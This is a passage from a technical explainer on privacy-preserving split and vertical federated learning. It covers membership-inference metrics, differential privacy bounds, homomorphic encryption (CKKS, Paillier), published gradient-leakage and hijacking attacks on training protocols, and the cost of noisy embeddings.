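Suppose a town has 100,000 people and 1,000 of them are in the training data. One attack flags 75% of the members (its true-positive rate) and 25% of everyone else (its false-positive rate). Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on members and non-members, is 75%, about the same as in P3SL. It flags 750 members and 24,750 other people, so only about 3% of the people it flags were in the data.

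A second attack flags only 1% of members and 0.001% of non-members. Its balanced accuracy is 50.5%, close to random guessing. But it flags ten members and about one non-member, so roughly ten of every eleven people it flags are members, and for those ten it is far worse than the first attack.

This is why privacy researchers increasingly prefer to report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. It shows how many members an attacker can identify while wrongly flagging very few non-members. Average accuracy hides these members, which was part of the problem Aerni and colleagues found in earlier evaluations, but it is still commonly reported. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, reports that defences based on knowledge distillation typically cut attack accuracy to about 50–55%. That could mean that everyone is safe, or that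 a few people in every hundred are certain to be exposed. Fan and colleagues' result for L2 regularisation has the same weakness.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits both measures, for every possible attack. Let M be the randomised procedure that produces whatever the attacker sees. Let D be a dataset that contains Anna's record, and D′ the same dataset without it. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such pairs in either order and every set S of possible outputs,

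Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

An attack on Anna's membership is a rule that answers "in" for some outputs and "out" for the rest. Let S be the outputs for which it answers "in". Then Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is its true-positive rate, TPR, and Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] is its false-positive rate, FPR. The definition therefore says directly that

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

The attacker may know every other record and have unlimited computing power, and the bound still holds.

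To limit accuracy, set δ to 0 and apply the definition again with D and D′ exchanged, this time to the outputs for which the attack answers "out". This gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε(1 − TPR). Adding the two inequalities, and writing A for the balanced accuracy (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2, gives

2A ≤ e^ε(2 − 2A), and so A ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

| Epsilon (with δ = 0) | Highest possible balanced accuracy | Highest possible true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% |
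|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At an epsilon of 1 the guarantee is strong, because an attacker who accepts one false accusation per thousand non-members can identify fewer than three in every thousand members. At 4 it still limits confident accusations, though the bound on accuracy is almost useless. At 8 it rules out practically nothing. Actual attacks may do much worse than the bound allows, but then the evidence of protection comes from tests of those attacks. For example, in Yuan and colleagues' noisy versions, with epsilons of 5 and 10, the attack on the embeddings scored close to 0.5, while the guarantees would allow accuracies above 99%. The attack had scored nearly as badly without noise, so the experiment provides little evidence about what the noise contributed.

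Delta should also be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. A procedure that picked one of 1,000 records at random and published it in full would satisfy the definition with an epsilon of 0 and a delta of 0.001, although it would always expose somebody. Yuan and colleagues used a delta of exactly 0.001 for a credit dataset with 1,000 records.

The guarantee above covers one record, but a patient may have several. If Anna has three records, one for each hospital stay, an epsilon of 1 per record becomes 3 for Anna, and the limit on an attacker's accuracy rises from 73% to 95%.

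With the same noise, epsilon can differ between observers. Training usually draws a random batch of records at each step, and an attacker who doesn't know whether a person's record was in a given batch learns less from it. Yuan and colleagues include this added protection when they calculate epsilon for the server and outsiders, but not for the other parties, who must know the batch to process the same people. To restore some of the protection against those parties, they suggest that each party process a larger batch and secretly leave out the gradients of randomly chosen records.

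### Input privacy and output privacy

Encryption keeps the data secret during training (input privacy) but doesn't limit what the finished model reveals (output privacy). Ricciato (2023), of the EU statistics office Eurostat, describes input privacy technologies as ways to compute "the exact predefined output". So if the finished model reveals who was in the data, it reveals just as much when the training was perfectly secret.

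Suppose the hospital and the bank train their model without protection and let a lender query it. The lender has the records of 2,000 people and wants to know which 1,000 of them were in the training data. The model gives a confidence of at least 95% for 600 of the 1,000 members and 200 of the 1,000 others. If the lender flags all 800 as members, it gets a true-positive rate of 60%, a false-positive rate of 20% and a balanced accuracy of 70%.

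Now the parties train again with the same random choices, but under perfect encryption, so the server learns nothing and its attack fails. The calculation is the same, so the final weights and the model's answer to every query are also the same. The lender's attack therefore works as well as before, flagging the same 600 members and the same 200 non-members.

If the parties instead released a model trained with differential privacy at an epsilon of 0.5 and a delta of 0, no attack with a false-positive rate of 20% could have a true-positive rate above 33%. The noise this requires may make the model's predictions worse. It also doesn't necessarily protect anyone from the server, which would see every embedding unprotected if it added the noise itself. For vertical training, NIST suggests having a trusted participant add the noise after the matching, or adding it under homomorphic encryption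 or multiparty computation.

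## Homomorphic encryption of embeddings

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data that it can't read. In split learning, the client encrypts each embedding before sending it. The server runs its layers on the encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted result, which only the client can decrypt. The reconstruction attacks described earlier all start from a readable embedding, so they fail if the server never gets one. But the computation runs hundreds or thousands of times slower than it would on unencrypted data. Other messages can also reveal the embedding, as happened in one of the first protocols for training this way.

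### How CKKS works

Most of this work uses CKKS, a scheme that Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song published in 2017. *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) calls it the main scheme in modern machine learning. CKKS suits neural networks because it handles fractions and the networks tolerate the small errors it introduces.

A toy version with single numbers shows the idea. Suppose the client wants to encrypt the value 3.

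1. **Encoding.** Encryption works on whole numbers, so the client multiplies the value by a scaling factor Δ and rounds. With Δ = 10, the value 3 becomes 30. A larger Δ keeps more decimal places.
2. **Encryption.** The client has a secret key, s = 5. It picks a random number a = 20 and a small random error e = 2, and computes b = 30 + 2 − 20 × 5 = −68. All the arithmetic is modulo 97, so only the remainder after division by 97 counts, and b becomes 29. The ciphertext is the pair (29, 20).
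3. **Computation.** The server can add two ciphertexts part by part, which adds the values inside them. It can also multiply both parts by a number it knows, such as one of its weights.
4. **Decryption.** The client computes b + a × s = 29 + 100 = 129, which leaves 32 modulo 97. Dividing by Δ gives 3.2 instead of 3.

The error is large here only because the numbers are tiny. Real systems often set Δ to about two million (2²¹) or a trillion (2⁴⁰), which makes the error a very small fraction of the value.

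In real CKKS, s, a, b and e are polynomials with N coefficients, where N is a power of two such as 8,192. One ciphertext can hold up to N/2 values, and one operation acts on all of them at once. This packing makes CKKS practical. The 4,096-number ResNet-18 embedding described earlier would exactly fill one ciphertext with N = 8,192. To add up values within one ciphertext, the server needs to rotate them, moving each to another slot. Rotations are among the slower operations.

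The server can perform only a limited number of multiplications in a row. Multiplying two encoded values also multiplies their scaling factors, giving Δ², so the server divides by roughly Δ to restore the scale. Each division uses up one prime from a list the client chose at the start, and the server can't multiply once the list runs out. A longer list requires a larger N to stay secure, which slows every operation. The alternative is bootstrapping, which restores the supply of multiplications without decrypting anything. Lim and colleagues describe it as extremely expensive and often the main bottleneck.

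The server can only add and multiply, so it can only compute polynomials. This is enough for a linear layer. ReLU, the common step that replaces negative numbers with zero, isn't a polynomial, so the server has to approximate it or leave it to the client.

### What the server learns

The server sees the public key, the settings, and the number and size of the ciphertexts. If the encryption is secure, the server learns nothing about the encrypted values, including the intermediate results of its own computation.

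This secrecy depends on the difficulty of the ring learning with errors (Ring-LWE) problem. The server has many pairs (a, b) that all depend on the same secret s. Without the errors, it could find s by ordinary algebra, but with a small unknown error in each coefficient, no known method can do so in a practical amount of time at the recommended settings. Nobody has proved that problems of this kind are hard, but *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy* explains that, if they are, CKKS provably meets a standard definition of security: an attacker who picks two messages and receives an encryption of one of them can't tell which it is.

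Secrecy also depends on who holds the key. In the running example, the hospital and the bank both send embeddings, and the server can combine their ciphertexts only if they use a common key. If each had a full copy of the secret key, the bank could read any of the hospital's ciphertexts that the server passed on. The training systems below avoid this problem by having only one client. Several clients can instead split the key among themselves so that they must cooperate to decrypt, which is a form of multiparty computation.

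### Paillier can only add

Paillier's cryptosystem, from 1999, is simpler. The public key is a number n, the product of two large secret primes. Multiplying two ciphertexts modulo n² adds the numbers inside them, and raising a ciphertext to a known power k multiplies its number by k:

E(x) · E(y) = E(x + y) and E(x)^k = E(kx).

A server that holds its weights in plaintext can compute a linear layer exactly on Paillier ciphertexts. Paillier doesn't support multiplying two ciphertexts, so the server can't evaluate a polynomial approximation of ReLU on them or apply encrypted weights to an encrypted embedding.

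Basic Paillier encrypts one number at a time. With a 2,048-bit key, each ciphertext takes 512 bytes, so an embedding of 4,096 numbers grows from 16 kB to about 2 MB. A CKKS ciphertext holding the same embedding takes about 0.25 MB with a 120-bit modulus.

### Split Ways

Khan, Nguyen and Michalas (2023), in *Split Ways*, trained a small network under CKKS to sort heartbeats into five types. They used 13,245 heartbeats from the MIT-BIH collection for training and the same number for testing, each with 128 measurements. The network had the U-shaped configuration, so the client kept the labels. For each batch of four heartbeats, training went as follows:

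1. The client runs two convolutional layers on each heartbeat, which gives an embedding of 256 numbers. It encrypts the embeddings and sends them.
2. The server has a single linear layer, with readable weights. It applies this layer to the encrypted embeddings and returns five encrypted scores for each heartbeat.
3. The client decrypts the scores, turns them into probabilities with the softmax function, and computes the loss.
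4. The client computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores, and another with respect to the server's weights. It sends both unencrypted.
5. The server updates its weights and returns the gradient for the embeddings, also unencrypted. The client updates its own layers.

Khan and colleagues tried five sets of encryption settings. An epoch is one pass through the training data. Traffic is given in the units printed in the paper.

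| Training | N | Bits in each prime | Δ | Accuracy | Seconds per epoch | Traffic per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One machine, unencrypted | – | – | – | 88.06% | 4.80 | 0 |
| Split, unencrypted | – | – | – | 88.06% | 8.56 | 33.06 Mb |
| Split, encrypted | 8,192 | 60, 40, 40, 60 | 2⁴⁰ | 85.31% | 50,318 | 37.84 Tb |
| Split, encrypted | 8,192 | 40, 21, 21, 40 | 2²¹ | 80.63% | 48,946 | 22.42 Tb |
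| Split, encrypted | 4,096 | 40, 20, 20 | 2²¹ | 85.41% | 14,946 | 4.49 Tb |
| Split, encrypted | 4,096 | 40, 20, 40 | 2²⁰ | 80.78% | 18,129 | 4.57 Tb |
| Split, encrypted | 2,048 | 18, 18, 18 | 2¹⁶ | 22.65% | 5,018 | 0.58 Tb |

With the best settings, an epoch took over four hours, about 1,700 times as long as the 8.56 seconds it took without encryption. Part of that gap arose because the unencrypted network ran on a GPU and the encrypted layer on a CPU. With the smallest settings, training failed, and accuracy was 22.65%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing among five classes.

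The units are probably megabytes and terabytes, not megabits and terabits, because sending 256 numbers of 32 bits for each of 13,245 heartbeats already takes 108 megabits in one direction. The client and server ran on the same machine in these tests, so the times exclude transfer over a real network. Sending 4.49 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would add another ten hours per epoch.

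The best encrypted run lost 2.65 percentage points of accuracy, but encryption may not be the cause. Khan and colleagues also changed the server's optimiser, the rule for updating its weights, from Adam to plain gradient descent in the encrypted runs. The run with Δ = 2⁴⁰ suggests the optimiser is responsible, because its rounding errors should be negligible, yet it scored no better than the best run with Δ = 2²¹.

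Simplifying the network before encryption caused a larger loss of accuracy. The original network had another fully connected layer and reached 98.9%. That layer was removed to keep the encrypted computation manageable, and the unencrypted baseline in the table is about eleven points lower. Comparing encrypted training only with the simplified network leaves out this loss.

### How two gradients gave the embedding away

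The leak is in step 4. For a linear layer, the gradient for each weight is one entry of the embedding times one entry of the output gradient (the gradient with respect to the scores). Suppose that there are only two classes, the embedding is (2, −1), and the output gradient is (0.3, −0.3). The client then sends these weight gradients:

| | Output gradient 0.3 | Output gradient −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
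| Embedding entry 2 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Embedding entry −1 | −0.3 | 0.3 |

The server can recover the embedding without using the ciphertext, because it has the four products and the output gradient. Dividing the products 0.6 and −0.3 by the gradient entry 0.3 gives the embedding's values, 2 and −1.

With a batch of four records, the client sends the sum of the four records' products, so simple division no longer works. Let z_ik be entry k of record i's embedding, and δ_ic the output gradient of record i for class c. The server receives

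G_kc = z_1k δ_1c + z_2k δ_2c + z_3k δ_3c + z_4k δ_4c, for c = 1, …, 5.

For each k, the server has five equations with four unknowns, because it knows every G and every δ. One equation is redundant, since softmax makes each record's five output gradients add up to zero. The remaining four determine the unknowns unless the records' output gradients are linearly dependent, for instance if one is a multiple of another, which is unlikely. The server can use the same coefficients to solve for all 256 entries and so recover all four embeddings.

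In general, this works for batches smaller than the number of classes. A model that predicts only whether a patient will fall into debt has two classes, so the server could solve only batches of one patient. From a batch of 64 patients, it would get a single weighted sum of their embeddings.

Khan and colleagues acknowledge in their description of the protocol that sending both gradients leaks the embeddings. They send both to keep the server's weights readable and the number of encrypted multiplications small. Even so, they conclude in their abstract that "raw training data privacy is preserved". *Love or Hate?* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) applies the protocol, with the same exchange, to PTB-XL, a larger collection of heart recordings.

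*Split Without a Leak* (Nguyen, Khan and Michalas, 2023), by the same three researchers as *Split Ways*, later demonstrated the attack. The server requested batches of five, to match the five classes. The embedding it recovered looked very similar to the real one, and parts of it resembled the patient's heartbeat. Because of the redundant equation, a batch of five has one unknown too many for a unique solution, so the original batch size of four was, if anything, easier to attack.

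The output gradient alone also reveals the label, which the U-shape was supposed to hide. With softmax and cross-entropy loss, each entry of this gradient is the predicted probability of a class, minus 1 if that class is the correct one. Only the correct class can therefore have a negative entry. In the example above, the server can infer from (0.3, −0.3) that the second class is correct and that the model gave it a probability of 0.7.

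### The repair and its gaps

In the repaired protocol, the client sends only the output gradient. The server multiplies it by the encrypted embeddings it already holds to get the encrypted weight gradient. Updating the weights with this gradient encrypts them too, and their errors build up. To clear the errors, the server adds a mask of fixed noise to the encrypted weights and sends them to the client. The client decrypts the masked weights and returns them, and the server subtracts the mask.

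Nguyen and colleagues also packed the data better. With batches of four, an epoch on MIT-BIH took 8,101 seconds and used 240 Gb of traffic, and the accuracy was 83.49%. They describe this as about six times faster than Split Ways, with almost 160 times less traffic, but they compare it with the slow setting in the first encrypted row of the table. Compared with the best Split Ways setting, their protocol was 1.8 times faster and used 19 times less traffic, but lost another 1.9 points of accuracy.

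On PTB-XL, the repaired protocol took 28 hours per epoch, while the old one took 20. Its accuracy was 58.7%, compared with 65.4% for the old protocol and 67.7% without encryption. Larger batches sped up training but could hurt accuracy. With batches of 64 on MIT-BIH, an epoch took only 987 seconds, but accuracy fell to 62%.

The repair stops the client from sending the weight gradient directly to the server, but the server can still read the output gradient, so it learns every label and predicted probability.

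The server may also be able to recover the weight gradient from the refreshed weights. Each refresh gives the server readable weights again, and with plain gradient descent, the difference between the old and new weights is the learning rate times the weight gradient. The published algorithm refreshes the weights after every batch, so the server could divide the difference by the learning rate, which it knows, and solve the same equations as before. Encryption errors would make the result less accurate, since dividing by a learning rate of 0.001 magnifies them a thousandfold. Refreshing less often would also help protect the embeddings, because the difference would then mix more records than the server can separate. Nguyen and colleagues don't test this attack, so it is unclear how much their repair protects the embeddings in practice.

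A malicious server has an easier attack in both protocols. It can return five encrypted entries of the embedding instead of the five scores. The client decrypts them, treats them as scores and sends back the output gradient. The server reads the probabilities from that gradient and subtracts their logarithms to get the differences between the five entries.

### CURE

Kanpak, Shabbir and colleagues (2024), in *CURE*, close these routes by never giving the server a readable gradient or readable weights. They also reverse the split: the server runs the first layers, and the client runs the last ones and holds the labels. The intended user is a client that owns a large dataset, such as genomic records, and wants someone else to store it and do most of the work. Training goes as follows:

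1. The client creates the keys, and the server encrypts its starting weights with the client's public key. The client can upload its data encrypted or leave it readable.
2. The server runs its layers under encryption and sends the encrypted output to the client.
3. The client decrypts this output, runs the last layers and computes the loss. It updates its own weights.
4. The client encrypts the gradient for the server's output and sends it. The server updates its weights without decrypting anything.

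If the client leaves the data unencrypted, CURE protects only the labels. A hospital that wanted to hide test results would have to use the encrypted option, which has more overhead.

Kanpak and colleagues prove that an honest-but-curious server learns nothing from the exchange if the encryption is secure. They use a simulator, a program that encrypts junk without access to the secret data. If the server could tell the simulator's messages from the real ones, it could break the encryption, so it can't learn anything from the real messages that it couldn't learn from encrypted junk. The proof doesn't cover a malicious server, which could compute the wrong thing. They suggest having the server prove that it did each computation correctly, but leave that to future work.

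The headline result is that CURE is up to 210 times faster than earlier systems. That figure compares one encrypted layer on 40 processor cores with a fully encrypted system from 2019 on 30 cores. The fairer comparisons are these:

| Task | Earlier system, hours per epoch | CURE, hours per epoch | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, everything encrypted, 30 cores | about 667 | 5.46 | 122 |
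| PTB-XL, one encrypted layer, 6 cores | 20.15 | 5.28 | 3.8 |
| PTB-XL, everything encrypted in CURE, 6 cores | 20.15 | 18.93 | 1.1 |

The earlier system in the PTB-XL rows is the protocol from *Love or Hate?*, which encrypts only the server's single layer. The 3.8-fold speed-up is therefore the best guide to how much faster CURE is than earlier encrypted split learning.

Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in all four networks tested. On LeNet, a small network for recognising digits, it fell from 98.95% to 98.76%. These figures come from simulations in which Kanpak and colleagues trained unencrypted networks with a polynomial in place of ReLU and added the amount of error they had measured for each encrypted operation. They also ran encrypted and unencrypted training side by side for three epochs and found differences of less than one part in a million. This makes the simulation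 credible for small networks, though it isn't the same as training one to the end under encryption.

Outsourcing layers to the server doesn't always save the client time, because encrypting and decrypting take time too. With LeNet, the client needed 23 seconds to do everything itself without encryption. Its time rose to 37 seconds when the server took over the first two layers, then fell to 15 seconds with three layers on the server and 2.3 seconds with nine. But each additional layer slows down the server. Even on 40 cores, its time per record rose from 0.2 seconds with one layer to 3.2 seconds with nine. *TL++ (2026)*, which proposes a different way of distributing training, describes CURE's overhead as still substantial for deep networks that need many training steps.

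### Encrypted computation in 2025 and 2026

Newer systems can train a small network under encryption without help from the client. *ReBoot* (Pirillo and Colombo, 2025) does this for multilayer perceptrons. Ordinary training sends one gradient back through the whole network, which requires many multiplications in a row. ReBoot shortens this path by giving parts of the network their own local error signals, and uses bootstrapping to refresh ciphertexts that can't support more multiplications. It matched the accuracy of unencrypted training on image and tabular datasets and was up to 8.83 times faster than earlier encrypted training. The client sends its encrypted data once and gets back an encrypted model, so it exposes no gradients during training.

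Using a finished model under encryption takes less computation than training one. *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (Kun, 2026) reports timings for software that converts ordinary models into encrypted ones. On a single processor thread, a three-layer network for detecting card fraud took 2 seconds per transaction with encryption and 0.5 milliseconds without, a 4,000-fold slowdown. This is an easy case, because the input fits in one ciphertext and the network needs no bootstrapping. A ten-layer convolutional network took 20 minutes, and the larger examples needed 60 to 90 GiB of memory.

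Graphics processors greatly speed up encrypted computation. Kun reports that an encrypted recommendation model that took five minutes on one processor thread ran in about half a second on a single high-end graphics processor. The unencrypted model took 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, so the encrypted version was still about 50 times slower, even on much better hardware. A hospital that needs one prediction when a patient leaves may accept a delay of half a second or even 20 minutes, but such delays are much harder to accept when training on many thousands of records for dozens of epochs.

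Language models are even harder to run under homomorphic encryption. Existing systems already split the work much as split learning does, with the client turning its text into embeddings and encrypting them before sending them. The rest of the model runs under encryption, including steps such as softmax that need polynomial approximations, which take a lot of computation. Lim and colleagues conclude that these systems remain "far from practical deployment".

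### Sharing decrypted results can reveal the key

In 2020, Li and Micciancio showed that an attacker who has both a CKKS ciphertext and its decrypted value may be able to compute the secret key, a weakness that exact schemes were thought to avoid. *Making CKKS More Secure*, by the developers of the OpenFHE encryption library, explains that the decrypted value contains information about the error that protects the key.

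In the toy example, the server has the ciphertext (29, 20), and the client publishes the decrypted value, 3.2, which is 32 before the division by Δ. The server knows that 29 + 20 × s equals 32 modulo 97, so 20 × s equals 3 modulo 97, which gives the secret key, s = 5. If the client had published exactly 3, the server would know only that 20 × s equals 1 plus an unknown error, modulo 97. The server could try every small error in the toy example, but a real ciphertext has thousands of errors, with too many combinations to try.

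*Remark on the Security of CKKS Scheme in Practice* (Cheon, Hong and Kim, 2020) discusses which applications are vulnerable to this attack. A client that keeps its decrypted results to itself is safe from it, and in CURE's training the client returns only encrypted gradients. But if the client decrypts the finished model and publishes it, the server could compare the published weights with the encrypted ones it still has, recover the key, and then read every embedding it had stored. The repaired protocol of Nguyen and colleagues is more exposed, because the client returns decrypted weights throughout training. Whether the server could recover the whole key would depend on how many of the packed values the client returned and how precisely.

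The usual defence is to mask the encryption error by adding fresh random noise to a result before sharing it. *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy* uses the mathematics of differential privacy to calculate how much noise is needed. This noise protects the key but doesn't limit what the model reveals about patients, so a model released this way isn't differentially private with respect to their data. Switching from CKKS to another scheme may not remove the problem, since Cheon, Choe and colleagues (2024) dispute that only CKKS is affected.

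### How long the secrecy lasts

A server can store encrypted embeddings and decrypt them later if the encryption is broken. Paillier encryption is broken once someone factors the public modulus n into its two primes. RSA moduli are also products of two primes, so the records for factoring RSA numbers show which Paillier keys are too short.

*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) reports factoring an 896-bit number with the AI model Claude on 19 September 2026. According to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026), the work ran on idle graphics processors and broke a 16-day-old factoring record of 862 bits. In November, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit keys, while 2,048-bit keys remained secure.

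A Paillier key of 896 bits or fewer no longer reliably keeps data secret, and 1,024 bits is too short for medical data. Doubling the key length doubles the size of each ciphertext and makes encryption roughly eight times slower with ordinary arithmetic, so a system whose published results look fast with a 1,024-bit key may be impractical with a secure one.

A large quantum computer would break even 2,048-bit keys. Paillier may also have weaknesses that don't depend on quantum computers. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, so Paillier may or may not be among them. They said the new US standards for resisting quantum computers are not affected.

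CKKS is based on lattice cryptography, as are several US post-quantum standards, and its supporters often cite resistance to quantum computers as an advantage. A November 2026 result from Anthropic makes that resistance less certain. Anthropic found a quantum algorithm for some lattice problems, including some versions of Ring-LWE, and the computation it needs grows much more slowly with problem size than that of earlier attacks. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, found that at the sizes used in the US standards, the algorithm would need vastly more computation than existing attacks, which are themselves far out of reach. Anthropic found no improvement for ordinary computers. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) concludes that the results don't break lattice-based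 cryptography.

However, CIRG expects the attack to improve further, and its assessment covers the standards but not the much larger rings that CKKS uses. It also recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that one can fail without exposing the data, but this is hard to do when the server must compute on the ciphertexts. A hospital can add a second layer of encryption to its CKKS ciphertexts in transit, but the server has to remove that layer before computing, which leaves the ciphertexts protected only by Ring-LWE.

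Moving to a stronger scheme later protects only new messages. If a server kept the hospital's encrypted embeddings from 2026 and someone broke the scheme in 2046, the server could decrypt them and use whatever reconstruction attacks existed by then, while many of the patients were still alive. Frequent key changes limit the damage from one factored Paillier key or one leaked CKKS key, but they wouldn't help against a practical attack on Ring-LWE, which would allow decryption of ciphertexts under every key.

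## Differentially private noise on each embedding

A client can also protect its embeddings by adding random noise before sending them. This takes little computation and needs no key. The protection doesn't depend on a mathematical problem remaining unsolved, and because the client never sends the exact embedding, no later discovery in cryptography can expose it. However, the noise reduces the accuracy of the server's results, and a strong guarantee can require noise many times larger than the embedding itself.

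### Clipping and adding noise

For each record, the hospital does the following:

1. It computes the embedding z and its length ‖z‖, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates.
2. If the length exceeds a fixed limit C, it shrinks the embedding to length C. In symbols, it replaces z with z · min(1, C/‖z‖). This is clipping.
3. To every coordinate it adds an independent random number from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and it sends the result.

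Clipping is necessary because noise can only hide differences up to a known size. The sensitivity, Δ, is the furthest an embedding can move when its input record changes. Clipped embeddings lie in a ball of radius C, where any two points are at most 2C apart, so Δ is at most 2C for any encoder. Without clipping, training could enlarge the embeddings until the noise had little effect.

The result is local differential privacy. The inequality is the same as for membership, but it compares any two possible versions of Anna's record instead of datasets with and without her. The noise therefore hides her test results from a server that may well know she is a patient.

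Laplace noise gives the same guarantee with δ = 0. The client limits the sum of the coordinates' absolute values to C, then adds noise of scale 2C/ε to each coordinate. This works better for vectors with few coordinates. If the absolute values of 128 equal coordinates sum to 1, the vector's Euclidean length is only about 0.09, so this clipping leaves much less signal than limiting the Euclidean length to 1.

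Differential privacy also has the post-processing property, which means that nothing the server computes from a noisy embedding can weaken the guarantee unless the server gets more information about the record. The same ε holds if the server removes noise with a neural network, trains a decoder or searches with an image generator, and the server can reuse a noisy release any number of times. *Data Privatization in Vertical Federated Learning with Client-wise Missing Problem* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) relies on this property. Its clients release noisy information about their columns, and the server builds a synthetic table that analysts can use for any number of analyses. Joint training can't reuse a single release throughout, because the encoder keeps changing and the client has to send new embeddings in every epoch.

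### What a hundred epochs cost

Every new embedding of Anna's record tells the server a little more about it, and the costs add up, which is known as composition. For Gaussian noise, a convenient measure of the cost of one release is ρ = Δ²/(2σ²). After k releases the total is kρ, and the whole sequence satisfies differential privacy with

ε = kρ + 2√(kρ · ln(1/δ)).

Suppose the hospital clips to length 1, so that Δ = 2, and wants ε = 8 with δ = 0.00001. The formula then allows a total cost of about 1.05, which fixes the noise:

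| | One release | 100 releases |
|---|---|---|
| Noise per coordinate (σ) | 1.38 | 13.8 |
| Typical length of the noise in 128 dimensions | 15.6 | 156 |
| Greatest possible length of the embedding | 1 | 1 |

An exact calculation for Gaussian noise gives slightly lower values of σ, about 1.2 and 12.

The required noise grows with the square root of the number of releases. If the encoder hardly changed during training, the server could average Anna's 100 noisy embeddings and reduce the noise from 13.8 to 1.38, the same amount that a single release would have had.

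A frozen encoder mostly avoids this problem. The hospital sends one noisy embedding per record, with σ = 1.38, and the server can train its own layers on those embeddings for any number of epochs. But the encoder can't adapt to the task.

Joint training also leaks information about Anna through the encoder. The hospital uses her raw columns to update it, so her record slightly changes the embeddings of every other patient from then on. Adding up the privacy loss from her own embeddings doesn't account for this. The hospital would also have to add noise to its weight updates, or freeze the encoder.

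### Learning from many records and predicting for one

Training can still work when the noise is 156 times longer than the signal, because the errors are independent and average out. Suppose the server estimates the average embedding of 10,000 patients who fell into debt. Over 100 epochs, it receives a million noisy embeddings of them. If the encoder stays roughly constant, the error in the average is 13.8/1,000, or about 0.014 per coordinate, for a total length of about 0.16 in 128 dimensions. Noise in a network's weights averages out in a similar way, since each weight is updated using many records.

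A prediction for one new patient cannot rely on such an average. In the easiest case, the two outcomes are equally common, every patient who will fall into debt has the same embedding of length 1, and every other patient has the exact opposite embedding. Even then, the best possible guess from one noisy embedding is right 53% of the time with σ = 13.8 and 77% of the time with σ = 1.38.

Attackers face the same limit. A server trying to decide which of two equally likely records is Anna's can be right at most 77% of the time, whether it has one embedding with σ = 1.38 or 100 embeddings with σ = 13.8 each. Noise that blocks harmful inferences about Anna from a single embedding also blocks useful ones, such as predicting her debt. In vertical learning, the bank's columns may still support a decent prediction, but the hospital's embedding then contributes little to it.

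### Random batches don't hide anyone from the server

Privacy calculations often take credit for an observer's uncertainty about who is in each random batch, which allows the client to add much less noise. *BVFLMSP*, the system for predicting cancer patients' survival, takes this credit. For a clipping length of 1, its proof arrives at

σ ≥ 2p√(τ · ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where p is the share of the records in each batch and τ is the number of training steps. With 1% of the patients in each batch, 100 epochs take 10,000 steps, and for ε = 8 the formula requires σ = 0.85 instead of 13.8.

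In vertical learning, the server knows who is in each batch because it has to match the hospital's embedding with the bank's embedding of the same person and compare the prediction with that person's label. In *BVFLMSP*, the server holds a file of labels with patient IDs. The privacy analysis therefore can't count uncertainty about who is in a batch as protection. The server receives each person's embedding once per epoch, and the privacy loss from each release counts in full. With σ = 0.85, 100 epochs give an ε of about 390 against this server, rather than the 8 that would apply if batch membership were hidden.

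The privacy credit for random batch sampling can still be valid against an outsider who sees only the final model and never learns how the parties formed the batches. A single published ε therefore means little unless it is clear which observers the guarantee holds against.

### Noise on the weights doesn't protect the embeddings

Standard differentially private training adds noise to the gradients that update a network's weights. If the hospital does this, its weights reveal little about any one patient. But the server receives embeddings, and the hospital computes each one from a patient's exact record.

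Suppose the hospital picks its encoder's weights at random without looking at any data. The weights then reveal nothing about patients, so ε is 0. But if the encoder is a single wide linear layer, a server that learns the weights can still solve for each patient's columns from the embeddings.

Gawron and Stubbings (2022), in *Feature Space Hijacking Attacks against Differentially Private Split Learning*, tested this arrangement against a malicious server. The client clipped its gradients and added noise to them, while the server ran the hijacking attack, which steers the encoder towards embeddings the server can decode. On MNIST handwritten digits with ε = 10, the reconstructions were poor after 10,000 training steps but had very low error after 100,000. With ε = 0.5, the error was much higher after 100,000 steps but still falling. Gawron and Stubbings conclude that this kind of noise can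 at most delay the attack. The noise stops a model from memorising its training records, but the client must still learn a useful encoder, which is all the attack requires.

The U-shaped configuration doesn't prevent hijacking either. *Unleashing the Tiger* explains that the server can feed arbitrary numbers to the client's last layers, ignore the gradient that comes back, and send the encoder a false one.

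### Hijacking when the embeddings are noisy

Adding noise to the embeddings also protects against a malicious server. The client clips each embedding and adds noise after running the encoder, so the sensitivity is still 2C even if the server has tampered with the weights. However, the server could train the encoder to place patients with a certain diagnosis at one end of the ball of radius C and everyone else at the opposite end, so that the two groups' embeddings are about 2C apart, the worst case in the privacy calculation.

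*Secure Split Learning against Property Inference, Data Reconstruction, and Feature Space Hijacking* (Mao, Xin and colleagues, 2023) tests noisy embeddings as a defence against a hijacking server. The client keeps only the largest values in each embedding, limits their size, randomly sets some to zero and adds Laplace noise. The table gives the mean squared error of the server's reconstructions on MNIST and on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings.

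| Epsilon | MNIST | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.0206 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 1.98 | 456 |
| 1 | 1.94 | 4.49 |
| 4 | 1.92 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 1.91 | 0.10 |

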